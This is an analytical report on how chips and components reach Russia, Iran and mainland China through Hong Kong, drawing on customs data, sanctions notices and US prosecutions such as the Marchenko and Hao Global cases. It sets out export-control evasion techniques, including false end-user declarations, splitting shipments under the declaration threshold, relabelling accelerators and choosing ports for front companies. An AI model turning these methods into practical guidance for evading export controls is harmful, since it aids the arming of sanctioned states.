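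In November 2024 members of the US House of Representatives made similar accusations in a letter to the Treasury. The Hong Kong government called the letter "malicious slander" and an attempt to spread lies for political gain (*Govt rejects US slander*, 2024). It cited a finding by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, that Hong Kong was compliant overall. It added that more than 1,200 American companies operate in the city and warned that such attacks would hurt them too. When Ukraine's foreign minister asked Hong Kong to stop Russia using it to evade sanctions, the government told Reuters that it strictly enforces UN measures, according to Business Recorder.

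In these replies, the government mostly doesn't address the accusation about chips. The critics say Hong Kong companies supply Russia's arms industry, and the government answers that no law it enforces forbids this, so both claims can be true. The two sides do contradict each other on North Korea, where UN sanctions apply. The CFHK Foundation, which published Bickett's report, says the government has offered no examples of enforcement and that Hong Kong companies have helped with ship-to-ship transfers for years.

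Hong Kong's banks go further than its government in enforcing sanctions. StateWatch reports that some voluntarily follow American sanctions, even those against Hong Kong officials, because they need access to the dollar system. In December 2023 Washington threatened to sanction foreign banks that serve Russia's arms industry. During 2024 the city's largest banks were refusing payments from Russia, after US Treasury officials visited to warn them and mainland banks tightened their own rules. A bank could therefore close Trader B's account even if Trader B had broken no Hong Kong law.

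### What remains of cooperation with Washington

Hong Kong gives American export controls some indirect effect. Yau wrote in the letter that the city will not license the re-export of a listed item if it knows that the "originating country" would refuse to send the item to the same buyer or destination. Under that policy, the licensing office should refuse to license an H200 server for a mainland buyer whom BIS has turned down. The office might dispute that the United States is the originating country, since Nvidia designs the H200 there but has it made in Taiwan. The policy has no effect on shipments of ordinary microcontrollers, because nobody applies for a licence to re-export them.

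For unlisted goods, the department only gives advice. It tells traders to check the supplier country's rules, warns that they could lose future supplies if they break them, and links to the sanctions lists of major trading partners. In May 2020 it also told traders that the United States was ending a licence exception for civilian customers, according to HAFFA's *Strategic Trade Controls Circular No. 3/2020* (2020), a notice from the city's freight forwarding association.

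An American end-use check is a visit to a buyer to see whether it exists and still has the goods, or can account for them. BIS has posted an export control officer in Hong Kong for years to make these visits. The trade department's guidance, revised in July 2025, still describes "close bilateral and international co-operation" as part of the system. But neither that guidance nor the customs statistics mentions American end-use checks, so they do not show how many take place or how often Hong Kong officials help. BIS still adds Hong Kong companies to its Unverified List, as it did with Skytop.

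Hong Kong's cooperation with Europe is also limited. StateWatch finds that the European Union's customs agreement with Hong Kong is less demanding than its agreement with mainland China. Mainland customs must verify suspect invoices and certificates of origin on request, whereas Hong Kong only has to supply the information requested. The EU negotiated looser terms with Hong Kong because it regarded the city as a reliable partner.

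### Politics or trade

The Carnegie Endowment article of May 2023 argues that Hong Kong's government has chosen to let chips reach Russia through the city, and that it did so because of Beijing's control. Hong Kong once worked closely with American export officers, but two years after Beijing imposed the national security law, the city's leader publicly refused to act on Western sanctions. The city's chip exports to Russia doubled to $400 million in 2022, while mainland China's rose from $200 million to more than $500 million. The article cites an estimate that the two together accounted for nearly 90% of the world's chip exports to Russia between March and December 2022.

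The CFHK Foundation (2025) argues more broadly that Hong Kong is the hub, with Russia, Iran and North Korea as the spokes, and that the city now serves Beijing's priorities.

Carnegie supports its case by comparing Hong Kong with two other transshipment ports that American officials have long worried about. Singapore condemned the invasion within days, sanctioned four Russian banks and banned some exports. It was the ninth-largest exporter of chips to Russia in 2021, but those exports fell to almost nothing in 2022. The United Arab Emirates refused to join the sanctions. Its chip exports to Russia rose from $1.6 million to $24.3 million, and its exports of electronic parts rose sevenfold to almost $283 million. All three ports are busy, so if traffic alone explained the growth in exports to Russia, Singapore's should have grown too.

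The rival explanation is that Hong Kong is a large, long-established trading hub. It received 24.3% of the world's integrated circuit imports in 2020 and had been the top importer of electrical machinery and electronics since 2004. Officials can inspect only a small part of that traffic, and companies are cheap to set up. Diversion was also common long before Beijing tightened its control over the city. Insurgents in Iraq attacked coalition troops with bombs containing American electronics that had passed through Hong Kong, in a war China largely stayed out of. Local courts were fining companies for unlicensed chip exports to the mainland in 2010, and BIS had started requiring Hong Kong licences by 2017.

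The law also supports this account, since the ordinance that limits Hong Kong to UN sanctions dates from 1997, the year of the handover. Lee was describing a rule his predecessors also followed, so his statement is weak evidence of a change in policy.

Lee's claim that the city has no legal basis to act is less persuasive for exports. Beijing controls Hong Kong's foreign affairs, but Carnegie notes that the city treats export control as a trade matter within its own autonomy. The government can also change the control list by order. The latest update took effect on 30 May 2025, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Strategic Trade Controls Circular No. 5/2025* (2025). The government could list more of the chips that Russia needs and refuse to license them for Russia. This would be burdensome, because the list applies to every destination and the mainland buys such chips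 in enormous numbers. A narrower rule for Russia would be much less burdensome, but it would look like the unilateral sanction that Hong Kong says it will not impose.

### What the comparison can prove

Singapore is also a busy port, and it cut its recorded exports to Russia within a year, so heavy traffic does not make Hong Kong's trade with Russia unavoidable. The same cut may have been harder for Hong Kong, which sold Russia about $200 million of chips in 2021. Singapore sold Russia only about $10.6 million of semiconductor devices in 2019.

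Companies and banks probably contributed to the collapse, along with the ban. The ban Singapore announced in March 2022 covered military goods and the electronics, computer and telecommunications sections of its dual-use list. Common microcontrollers are mostly not on that list, so the ban did not cover them. Exporters may have stopped selling them anyway, out of caution or because banks would not handle the payments. A clear political signal can have this effect, which supports Carnegie's argument, but so can fear of American penalties, and the trade figures cannot separate the two.

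Singapore's direct exports to Russia are also an incomplete measure. If a distributor in Singapore sells chips to Trader A, and Trader C sends them to Moscow, Singapore records an export to Hong Kong. Singapore supplied 7.9% of Hong Kong's imports in 2024, according to the yearbook. Some of its lost trade with Russia may have continued through Hong Kong, and customs totals for Singapore and Russia alone would not show it.

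The Emirates pose a different problem for Carnegie's argument because Beijing does not govern them, yet their chip exports to Russia grew fifteenfold while Hong Kong's doubled. A government can evidently tolerate the trade for its own commercial reasons. Three ports are too few to tell whether an autonomous Hong Kong would have followed Singapore in 2022 or behaved like Dubai.

The two accounts are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Trade volume and the low cost of setting up a company explain why Hong Kong became a hub, and about half of the 2022 chip trade with Russia already existed in 2021. But these factors do not explain the government's political decision to leave the route open after the invasion. Beijing's influence is the most likely reason, because a Hong Kong leader could hardly sanction a partner that China supports. However, Carnegie infers this influence from the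 pattern of events and cites no instruction about chips.

### Choosing between four ports

A purchasing agent could also use Malaysia, which has become important in the AI accelerator trade. The table compares the four places as bases for a front company. Distances are straight-line distances from Hong Kong, Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and Dubai.

| | Hong Kong | Singapore | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates |
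|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident director | Not required | At least one | At least one | Usually not required in free zones |
| Licensing of listed goods | Imports and exports | Exports and some brokering | Exports and some brokering | Exports and re-exports |
| Sanctions on Russia | None | Own measures since March 2022 | None | None |
| Distance to Shenzhen | Shares a border | 2,600 km | 2,500 km | 5,900 km |
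| Distance to Moscow | 7,100 km | 8,400 km | 8,100 km | 3,700 km |
| Distance to Tehran | 6,200 km | 6,600 km | 6,300 km | 1,200 km |

Hong Kong's licensing law is stricter than Singapore's on imports. It requires a licence to import listed goods as well as to export them, so an importer of H200 servers should leave a record before selling them. Singapore, however, regulates some brokering, so its law could reach a middleman whose goods never enter the port. Malaysia went further on AI chips in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance American ones. Hong Kong still decides whether such chips need a licence by their 64-bit speed and encryption.

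Singapore and Malaysia require every company to have a resident director, which makes setting one up slightly harder than in Hong Kong. The founder must find a local person willing to take legal responsibility, and investigators can question that person. But service firms in both countries supply nominee directors, so the rule adds cost and some risk without keeping foreign owners out.

A port's distance from the buyer matters less than one might expect. A parcel of 20,000 microcontrollers weighs a few tens of kilograms at most, and air freight is a small part of the cost of a $100,000 order. Dubai is about half as far from Moscow as Hong Kong is, yet by Carnegie's figures Hong Kong sold Russia 16 times as many chips by value in 2022. Russian buyers more likely choose Hong Kong for its stock of parts and its many traders. Dubai is better placed to supply Iran, which is just across the Gulf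 and can be reached by small vessels.

The land border matters to a buyer in Shenzhen because a lorry can take heavy servers from a Hong Kong warehouse to a mainland data centre in a day. But accelerators need an American licence for Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so a smuggler gains from the border only after a buyer elsewhere has obtained the chips.

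## Ordinary chips bought for Russia and Iran

Most foreign parts in Russian weapons are common ones. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, studied 27 Russian military systems recovered in Ukraine and found at least 450 types of foreign component. Only 81 were on the American Commerce Control List, according to Bickett. A distributor could have sold the rest to most of the world without a licence.

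### Which step is illegal

A typical purchase involves two sales. A distributor with no reason to suspect the real destination can usually sell the chips lawfully to a Hong Kong trader. The trader then breaks American law by re-exporting them to Russia without the licence the EAR require. Hong Kong law normally allows both sales.

A trader who lies to the supplier can break American law before the goods leave the United States, even if they need no licence for Hong Kong. *United States of America v. Maxim Marchenko*, a 2023 criminal complaint by the U.S. Department of Justice against a Russian trader in Hong Kong, explains that nobody may mislead an American agency about an export, directly or through another person. For goods worth more than $2,500, an American exporter must generally file an electronic declaration that gives the destination and the recipient. If a customer lies about the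 destination, an honest exporter will repeat the lie in the declaration, and the customer is guilty of causing the false statement.

When a trader breaks the law also depends on when it finds the Russian buyer. Suppose a Hong Kong stockist buys 20,000 microcontrollers for its own shelves, and an importer in Moscow asks for them a month later. The stockist told its supplier the truth, so it breaks the law only when it ships the chips to Russia. The hypothetical Trader A had a Russian customer from the start, so its offence began earlier. Russian customs records would look the same in both cases, because they show only the last sale.

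Chips may also change hands several times before they reach the exporter. Agu Information Technology, a Hong Kong company formed shortly after the 2022 invasion, sent a Russian wholesaler more than 60,000 Intel chips worth $18.7 million in the last four months of that year, according to Bickett. Intel told the newspaper Nikkei that it had no record of dealing with Agu. If that is right, the chips passed through at least one other company before Agu got them. The German chipmaker Infineon told ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, that it is "extremely challenging" to monitor a product's resale throughout its life.

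### What Russian customs records show

Researchers measure this trade mostly with Russian import records, which they get from data companies or other investigators. The records can list the exporter, importer, maker and declared value of each shipment.

According to monthly figures in Bickett's report, Russia imported $490 million of goods of all kinds from Hong Kong in February 2022, but only $101 million in April. The monthly total had passed its pre-war level by August, and it reached almost $800 million in December. Imports of processors and controllers followed a similar pattern, rising from a low of $150,000 in July to more than $25 million in October.

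Bickett argues that Chief Executive John Lee gave smugglers a "green light" in October 2022 by refusing to enforce Western sanctions. The recovery was well under way by then, so Lee's refusal cannot have started it, though it may have reassured traders.

Four later studies each give a total for a particular part of the trade. The table divides each total by the number of months it covers, and the resulting averages differ widely.

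| Study | Period | What it counts | Total | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | January–June 2023 | Microelectronics | $528 million | $88 million |
| Bickett | August–December 2023 | All goods | $1,973 million | $395 million |
| Bickett | August–December 2023 | Goods under 11 high-priority codes | $750 million | $150 million |
| Bickett | December 2023 | The same codes, Western and allied brands only | $63.7 million | $63.7 million |
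| StateWatch | January 2024–February 2025 | High-priority Western goods from 55 suppliers | At least $55 million | $3.9 million |
| CFHK Foundation, 2026 | 2022–2024 | High-priority goods from 28 manufacturers in Europe | Over $200 million | About $6–8 million |

C4ADS produced its figure for a Bloomberg investigation. Most of the goods came from foreign subsidiaries of large American and European companies, such as Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and STMicroelectronics. In June 2023 Hong Kong overtook mainland China as a supplier of microelectronics to Russia.

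Bickett reports from the same investigation that more than 200 Russian businesses received 17,000 Texas Instruments chips worth $25 million between January and May 2023. That works out to nearly $1,500 a chip, but Texas Instruments mostly sells cheap chips, so 17,000 is probably the number of shipments.

Bickett's study for the CFHK Foundation, which campaigns for sanctions on Hong Kong banks, also uses data that C4ADS collected. He ranked the customs codes by value and found that 11 of the top 25 were on the Common High Priority List. Those 11 codes covered 74,318 shipments worth $750 million. That total excludes goods under the list's other 39 codes, so it understates the value of high-priority goods.

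The total is too high as a count of chips, however, because the four codes for integrated circuits add up to $354 million, less than half of it. The largest single code, at $214 million, covers network equipment such as routers and switches, and another $82 million was for computer processing units. Two of the four leading categories are equipment, though Bickett describes all four as semiconductors. The period is also uncertain, because he gives it as August to December in his text but April to December in the heading of his table. If the heading is right, the monthly average for high-priority goods was about $83 million instead of $150 million.

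StateWatch, working with two groups that campaign on Hong Kong, searched Russian records gathered by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. It found 55 Hong Kong suppliers of high-priority Western goods that met its minimum of $100,000.

The CFHK Foundation's second report, *Bypassing the Blockade* (2026), is about European technology. It covers 23 manufacturers headquartered in Europe and five Polish subsidiaries of global companies, according to StateWatch's summary. STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker based in Switzerland, accounts for $80.2 million of the total, in more than 7,600 shipments between March 2022 and February 2024. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, accounts for another $26.2 million.

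### Why the totals cannot show a trend

Between the two studies, the monthly average for Hong Kong's exports of Western goods to Russia falls by 94% after December 2023, from $63.7 million to $3.9 million. The studies define Western goods differently, which could by itself explain much of the gap. Part of the fall may be real, since the city's largest banks were refusing Russian payments during 2024.

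Bickett chose goods by the maker's nationality, whereas StateWatch seems to have chosen them by the country of manufacture. The countries of origin in StateWatch's report, led by Taiwan, the Czech Republic and the United States, account for nearly all of the $55 million, and Malaysia and Morocco are not among them. Factories in Malaysia, China and Morocco made most of the STMicroelectronics goods in the CFHK Foundation's study. StateWatch's method would leave out such chips, although it includes equipment from the Chinese company Lenovo if a European factory made it.

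If December was a typical month, Western and allied brands made up only about 42% of the high-priority goods in Bickett's data. Most of the rest presumably came from Chinese makers. A Chinese-made router with no American content or technology may fall outside the EAR, so a Hong Kong company could sell it to Russia without breaking American export rules. The $750 million therefore measures supplies useful to Russia's war effort rather than smuggling.

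Russian trade data have also been harder to get since 2024, according to StateWatch, which suspects that Russian sources are hiding official figures. A fall in recorded shipments may therefore not mean that fewer were sent. The studies' totals cannot be added together either, because Bickett's two reports both cover 2023 and may count some of the same shipments.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because they all rely heavily on Russian customs declarations, in which an importer can misstate the maker, the contents or the price. Their agreement that Hong Kong is a major supplier is still good evidence, since a false entry for one cargo would not create a trade of this size, but it is less useful for checking any particular company.

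### Who the exporters are

About 38% of the 55 suppliers StateWatch identified were founded after the February 2022 invasion, including eleven in 2023. Sanctions covered 30.9% of all the suppliers, but only about 10% of those founded in 2023 and none of those founded in 2024. Russian citizens founded eight of the suppliers, and people from Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Estonia and India founded another five.

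Some suppliers had share capital of only HK$1 to HK$100 and shared an address with other suppliers. StateWatch treats this combination as a sign of a shell company. Many lawful companies also have both features, so the suspicion about these suppliers rests on the customs records.

BK SMKs New Material Technology accounts for much of StateWatch's total. It sent Russia more than $20 million of networking equipment from Mellanox, an Nvidia brand whose products connect servers in data centres. The goods went through SMS Telecom FZCO, a logistics company in the United Arab Emirates that was already under sanctions. BK SMKs was not on any international sanctions list. The other 54 suppliers averaged about $650,000 each.

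StateWatch found that 54.4% of the goods came from Taiwan. The Mellanox equipment makes up about two-thirds of the Taiwanese total, and without it Taiwan's share would fall to roughly 28%. StateWatch recommends stronger controls on Taiwanese electronic components going through Hong Kong, but its figures better support investigating this one company's network equipment.

The traders in Bickett's December 2023 sample work in very different ways. The sample contains 6,489 shipments from 206 companies, and the shipments range in value from 12 cents to more than $3 million.

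Chipgoo Electronics sent 348 of those cargoes, worth $94,000 altogether, or about $270 each. All went to Altrabeta, an electronics company in St Petersburg that the United States has sanctioned. Chipgoo advertises Western chips on its website and seems to make little effort to hide. DEXP International sent 17 cargoes, but they were worth $4.71 million, more than any other company's. Its owner and sole director is a Russian citizen living in Hong Kong, and it shipped everything to one wholesaler in Vladivostok. Neither company resembles Piraclinos, the supposed fertiliser seller whose owners changed.

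Freight companies can connect traders that otherwise look separate. Corp-Link International Logistics sent 118 cargoes in its own name and appears in a "care of" line on 658 cargoes from 21 other companies. That is about a tenth of the sample. Corp-Link has been in business since at least 2009 and advertises in Russian. The records do not show what it knew about its customers' goods, but its files would be a good place to look for their buyers.

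The CFHK Foundation's 2026 report emphasizes large, regular traders more than new shells. A company that can trade openly for years has little reason to start again under a new name. Woeroon, the trader with an affiliate in Shenzhen, was among the top five suppliers for 18 of the 28 manufacturers, and no government had sanctioned it when the report came out. More than half of its shipments were microchips, according to *How Hong Kong Exports European Technology to Russia*, an article by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO. The second-largest trader, YW NL E-Commerce, made over 22,000 shipments worth $18.8 million, and only Britain had sanctioned it.

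### The Marchenko case

Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, ran several companies from an address on Castle Peak Road. The American case against him concerned OLED micro-displays, screens small enough to fit inside a rifle scope or a camera viewfinder. He bought them the way front companies buy chips. BIS classifies them as EAR99, like many cheap microcontrollers.

The maker, a New York State company that Bickett identifies as eMagin, sold displays openly until 2022 to Radiofid, a Russian company that said they were for rescue equipment. Radiofid ordered about 5,200 between 2017 and 2021, and the maker sent at least some of them to "Maxim" at the Castle Peak Road address. One of Marchenko's companies, Neway Technologies, paid for some of the orders. The Hong Kong route was therefore in use before anyone needed to hide the Russian customer.

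After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the maker stopped selling to Russian customers. In March it received an enquiry from "Amy Chan", purchase manager of Alice Components, another of Marchenko's Hong Kong companies. She wrote that the displays would go into electron microscopes for medical research in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Europe. The FBI traced her emails to an internet address also used by the phone of an employee at a Russian electronics seller, and concluded that she did not exist.

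Alice Components ordered 500 displays in June for $292,050. A Russian company, NPC Topaz, sent $292,000 to RG Solutions, the third of Marchenko's main companies, and described it as payment for consumer goods. RG Solutions then sent about $183,000 to the maker, which shipped the displays in two lots to a freight forwarder in Hong Kong. Both export declarations listed the forwarder as the ultimate consignee, although the EAR do not allow a forwarding agent to be one. An attentive official could have questioned the shipments for that reason alone.

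The buyers next ordered 2,000 displays for just over $1 million, this time naming China's National Health Commission as the recipient. According to Bickett, the maker had become suspicious and informed the authorities. In November 2022, at the request of investigators, it told "Amy" that it could not fill the order and referred her to a distributor that was an undercover company run by the FBI.

The buyers first ordered 50 displays from the undercover company, then another 2,450 for about $1.6 million. The employee using the name "Amy" warned Marchenko not to pay from Neway, evidently because the maker would recognise that company from the Russian orders. He paid from three other companies instead.

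| Company | Payments to the undercover company |
|---|---|
| Namfleg, a jewellery retailer | One, of $33,595 |
| RG Solutions | Eight, of $99,980 each |
| SSP | Five, of $99,972 each |
| Total | $1,333,295 |

After the FBI's company sent the first 50 displays, someone using internet addresses connected with NPC Granat, a Russian electronics company that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2016, checked the tracking number. The check is stronger evidence of the destination than the payments are, because the company would have had no reason to track a shipment meant for a Chinese health authority's microscopes.

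In January 2023 "Amy" signed an official end-user form that said the displays were for eye-surgery microscopes and similar equipment. The Commerce Department detained the next shipment, of 700 displays. Marchenko telephoned the undercover agent, introduced himself as Maxim from Alice Components and blamed a bank problem for the payments from other companies. That August he asked the agent to split the goods into parcels and declare each at under $2,500, the threshold for an export declaration. He suggested sending 100 displays in the first parcel, which would have been worth about $65,000 at the agreed price.

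The complaint charged Marchenko with seven offences, none of which was simply exporting without a licence. The smuggling charges depended on false statements about where the displays were going, so the case could succeed even though the goods were in the least restricted class. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and smuggling in February 2024. In July a judge sentenced him to three years in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian International Money Launderer Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*.

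The department reported that his companies had moved more than $1.6 million to the United States for the scheme. Almost four-fifths of that went to the FBI's company. The complaint describes only 550 displays, worth about $325,000, leaving the country after the invasion.

The case covered a small part of Marchenko's business. Sayari (2024), a company that sells trade data, found that his Hong Kong companies had made at least 2,771 shipments to more than 40 companies in Russia. Forty-five percent of the goods fell under customs codes that BIS considers important to the Russian military, and the shipments included integrated circuits and capacitors. Sayari does not show how many of the shipments broke American law.

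His papers also give reason to doubt customs values. Between June and November 2022, two of his companies invoiced a Russian buyer about $1.9 million for 959 displays, or nearly $2,000 each. Alice Components had paid the maker $584 each. The FBI agent believed the invoices were meant to satisfy banks, so the price may have been invented. If traders give customs similar papers, the totals in the data studies could be far from the amounts actually paid.

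In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* barred Marchenko from dealing in American exports until July 2034. The order at first applied only to him and those acting for him, but BIS can extend it to companies connected with him. The Russian employee behind "Amy" and a Russian director who arranged the payments appear in the complaint only as unnamed co-conspirators.

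### Parts for Iranian drones

Russia uses Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine, and these also depend on Western parts. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, took apart three Iranian models and found components from more than 70 manufacturers. American companies made 82% of the components, according to Bickett.

The public evidence about Hong Kong's part in this trade comes mainly from sanctions notices and indictments. They describe individual networks in detail but give no total comparable to those for Russia. The Treasury can sanction a company without proving its findings at trial.

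Hossein Hatefi Ardakani, who is based in Iran, led one of the better-documented networks. It bought drone parts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for a unit of the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force. In December 2023 the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Procurement Network Across Middle East and East Asia* announced sanctions on four people and ten organizations in Iran, Malaysia, Hong Kong and Indonesia.

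He used different suppliers for different parts, according to the U.S. Treasury. Dirac Technology, in Hong Kong, supplied antennas. ISM Tech, based in Malaysia and Hong Kong, supplied inertial measurement units, the sensors that track a drone's movement. Arta Wave, also based in both places, obtained thousands of servomotors, which move a drone's control surfaces. A Malaysian hobby company handled motors and fuel pumps. No single supplier would have seen the full list of parts, and an order for servomotors alone could have come from a model-aircraft shop.

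Prosecutors charged Ardakani the same month, together with Gary Lam, a resident of Hong Kong and mainland China. They allege that the two men bought American transistors, amplifiers and signal converters between September 2014 and September 2015, using companies in France, Canada and China. Only some of these companies knew who the real buyer was. The goods went to Hong Kong and then to Iran. The charges became public eight years after the last of these purchases.

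Another American indictment alleges that three defendants used companies in Hong Kong and mainland China to send electronics to Iran's military from May 2007 until at least July 2020. The Treasury's case against Hongkong Himark, the seller of drone motors, involved orders worth more than $1 million and invoices altered to hide the Iranian customer. Arttronix supplied components to a different Iranian buyer, and its co-owner later set up another company.

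These sums are small compared with the Russian trade. Woeroon alone sent Russia $27.9 million of goods. The Treasury publishes only the purchases it can document, so undocumented purchases may explain part of the difference. Even a cheap part can matter a great deal to a drone factory that cannot get it elsewhere.

American agencies have kept adding Hong Kong suppliers to their lists. On 26 February 2025 the Treasury sanctioned six front companies in Hong Kong and mainland China that bought parts for an Iranian drone and missile supplier, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Drone Procurement Network*. A later round that year concerned Iran Aircraft Manufacturing Industrial Company (HESA), a state-owned maker of drones and military aircraft, and showed that these routes carry factory equipment as well as electronic parts. Iran International's *US sanctions Iranian national,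 foreign firms over drone program support* reports that an Iranian company bought computer-controlled machine tools for HESA through Clifton Trading, in Hong Kong, and companies in Taiwan and mainland China.

Sanctions continued at the same pace after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In June the Treasury sanctioned nine targets over networks in Hong Kong and mainland China that had arranged arms deals worth millions of dollars, according to *US Treasury sanctions nine over Iran weapons procurement networks* (i24NEWS, 2026). On 29 September the Treasury and State departments sanctioned another 13. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) describes the action as part of an effort to isolate Iran economically and make it negotiate an end to the war.

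In September, the Treasury sanctioned EC Mojo Technology, a Hong Kong company, and its representative, Li Fen, alongside Kavoshcom, an Iranian company that bought connectors and other electronics for HESA, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). Kavoshcom also supplied the organisation responsible for Iran's solid-fuelled ballistic missiles. HESA had now appeared in two rounds of sanctions involving Hong Kong companies in little more than a year. It may not have replaced Clifton Trading with EC Mojo, since the two companies could have supplied different goods at the same time.

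## AI accelerators bought for mainland China

Exporting AI accelerators to Hong Kong requires the same American licence as exporting them to Shenzhen, so a smuggler gains nothing by naming a Hong Kong buyer on the export papers. A false buyer in Malaysia or Singapore was far more useful, at least until BIS extended its licence requirement to both countries in November 2026. Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said that exports to either country needed no licence when the defendants' shipments left the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

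In the American prosecutions of 2025 and 2026, the company named to the supplier was usually in Southeast Asia or the United States. Hong Kong companies have a known role in two of the six cases below, mostly as the payer or the hidden customer. Court papers usually call the chips GPUs (graphics processing units).

### ALX Solutions

Prosecutors accuse two Chinese nationals, Yang and Geng, of using a California company, ALX Solutions, to export accelerators without a licence. According to the Justice Department, ALX was founded shortly after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. ALX sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to export and business records.

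None of the supposed recipients paid ALX. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid instead, including one in China that sent $1 million in January 2024. The Hong Kong companies thus had the same role as the invented Trader B, while companies in Southeast Asia acted as consignees.

The lack of payments from Singapore and Malaysia is weak evidence by itself, because a freight forwarder doesn't normally pay for the goods it carries. The payments from Hong Kong and mainland China are stronger evidence, because ALX would have needed a licence to export to either place. The department groups the Hong Kong payments with those from the mainland, so Hong Kong's share is unknown.

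### Hao Global's first order

In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips that the department values at $160 million or more. Over $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China.

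The $160 million includes chips that never left the United States. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, cites Hsu's plea agreement in reporting that he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about that sum. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS special agent Fox (2025) found purchases of at least $60 million.

In October 2024, Hao Global ordered 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Each baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight accelerators, so Hsu paid about $22,500 per chip if all the boards were full. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, so the sale appeared to involve no export for them to check.

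The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, across the border from Hong Kong. In November a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, which served as the delivery point. The Wire China names no Hong Kong company as the recipient.

### Fortune Global, the hidden customer

A Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, had a larger part in Hsu's next order. On 15 January 2025 it wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 more baseboards. The boards would carry 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million.

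Fortune Global was incorporated in Hong Kong in 2020, and the Hong Kong register lists a person named Wang Lei as its sole owner. The Wire China found two signs that Shengda Global Service Technology, a logistics company in Shenzhen, controls it. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings.

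Fox doesn't name the Hong Kong company in his affidavit, but he describes it as part of a Shenzhen company's network and calls it the "ultimate customer" for some of the chips. A logistics company has no obvious use for 2,400 accelerators, so it was probably buying for somebody else, which would make it a front company. Fox does not identify the eventual user.

The deposit covered less than 3% of the price, and it is unclear who would have paid the rest. Fox writes that Hao Global also received money indirectly from mainland companies, some of it through front companies. The Wire China describes a network of intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, so the money could have come from several places besides Hong Kong.

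This time Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. The first 32 boards were ready in February 2025, but BIS agents detained them in Atlanta before they left the country.

### "Adapters" for Hong Kong

After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu began sending chips through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT business in the city, ran a relabelling operation there. Workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could not find anywhere else. The Wire China reports that investigators found five batches of disguised chips.

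A New York shipping company declared the goods as adapters that needed no licence and left their export classification blank. Its declarations listed an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. Employees told agents that someone in Hong Kong was directing the shipments.

Agents also found a bill of lading from March 2025 for three pallets containing 23 pieces described as "Sandkyan Adapter Group". The bill listed the Hong Kong company as both intermediate and ultimate consignee. The seller on the invoice was a company with a Colorado address, but the address was a shared office where nobody had heard of the company.

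Fox believes the pallets contained Nvidia accelerators, because the false description matches the one on disguised chips that agents did inspect. Agents found the papers two months after the shipment, so he had to infer the contents.

If Fox is right, the smugglers openly addressed accelerators to a Hong Kong company. An ordinary adapter can go to Hong Kong without a licence, so smugglers who declare accelerators as adapters have less need to lie about the recipient. But their plan fails if an inspector opens a box and recognises the accelerators. A smuggler who declares real servers for a real data centre in Malaysia doesn't face that risk at the American border.

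### Keeping Hong Kong out of the story

In May 2025 BIS removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse without telling the owners. The owners thought they had been robbed by a man who was actually an undercover agent, and a person affiliated with Fortune Global offered him $1 million to return the chips. The group wanted to inspect them first.

Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan helped arrange the inspection. Yuan ran a Virginia IT company owned by a larger one in Beijing. A contact acting for the Hong Kong company told him the inspectors must not say where the goods were going or mention China, and he agreed. Six inspectors checked the boxes on 27 May while agents watched. The group then wired the $1 million to a bank account the government had set up.

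BIS openly detained the equipment the next day. It valued the equipment, which included 91 H200 baseboards, at about $30.3 million. Yuan asked his colleagues how the Hong Kong company was connected to the goods, because they needed an answer for investigators.

The answer they worked on did not mention Hong Kong. In one version, a Singapore company had bought the equipment from an American supplier and sold it to a second Colorado company, which leased it to Yuan's firm. A planning document described this Colorado company as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". The planners considered building a simple website for it. Yuan doubted the story because the dates on the existing papers did not match it.

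These are still allegations, but the messages Fox quotes are good evidence that the group saw a Hong Kong customer as a liability. They also suggest that Hong Kong's quick and cheap company formation mattered little to the group. Its shell companies were in Colorado, where they could pose as domestic customers.

Yuan's office also stored 85 older A100 chips, worth about $663,000, for the Hong Kong company. On 30 May the office received a parcel from Hong Kong containing hundreds of printed SANDKYAN labels. Yuan allegedly let an employee remove the Nvidia labels but not add false ones, which he thought would look suspicious. The export papers for these chips first named a company in Germany and then, after agents visited the warehouse, one in Taipei. BIS detained the chips before they were flown out.

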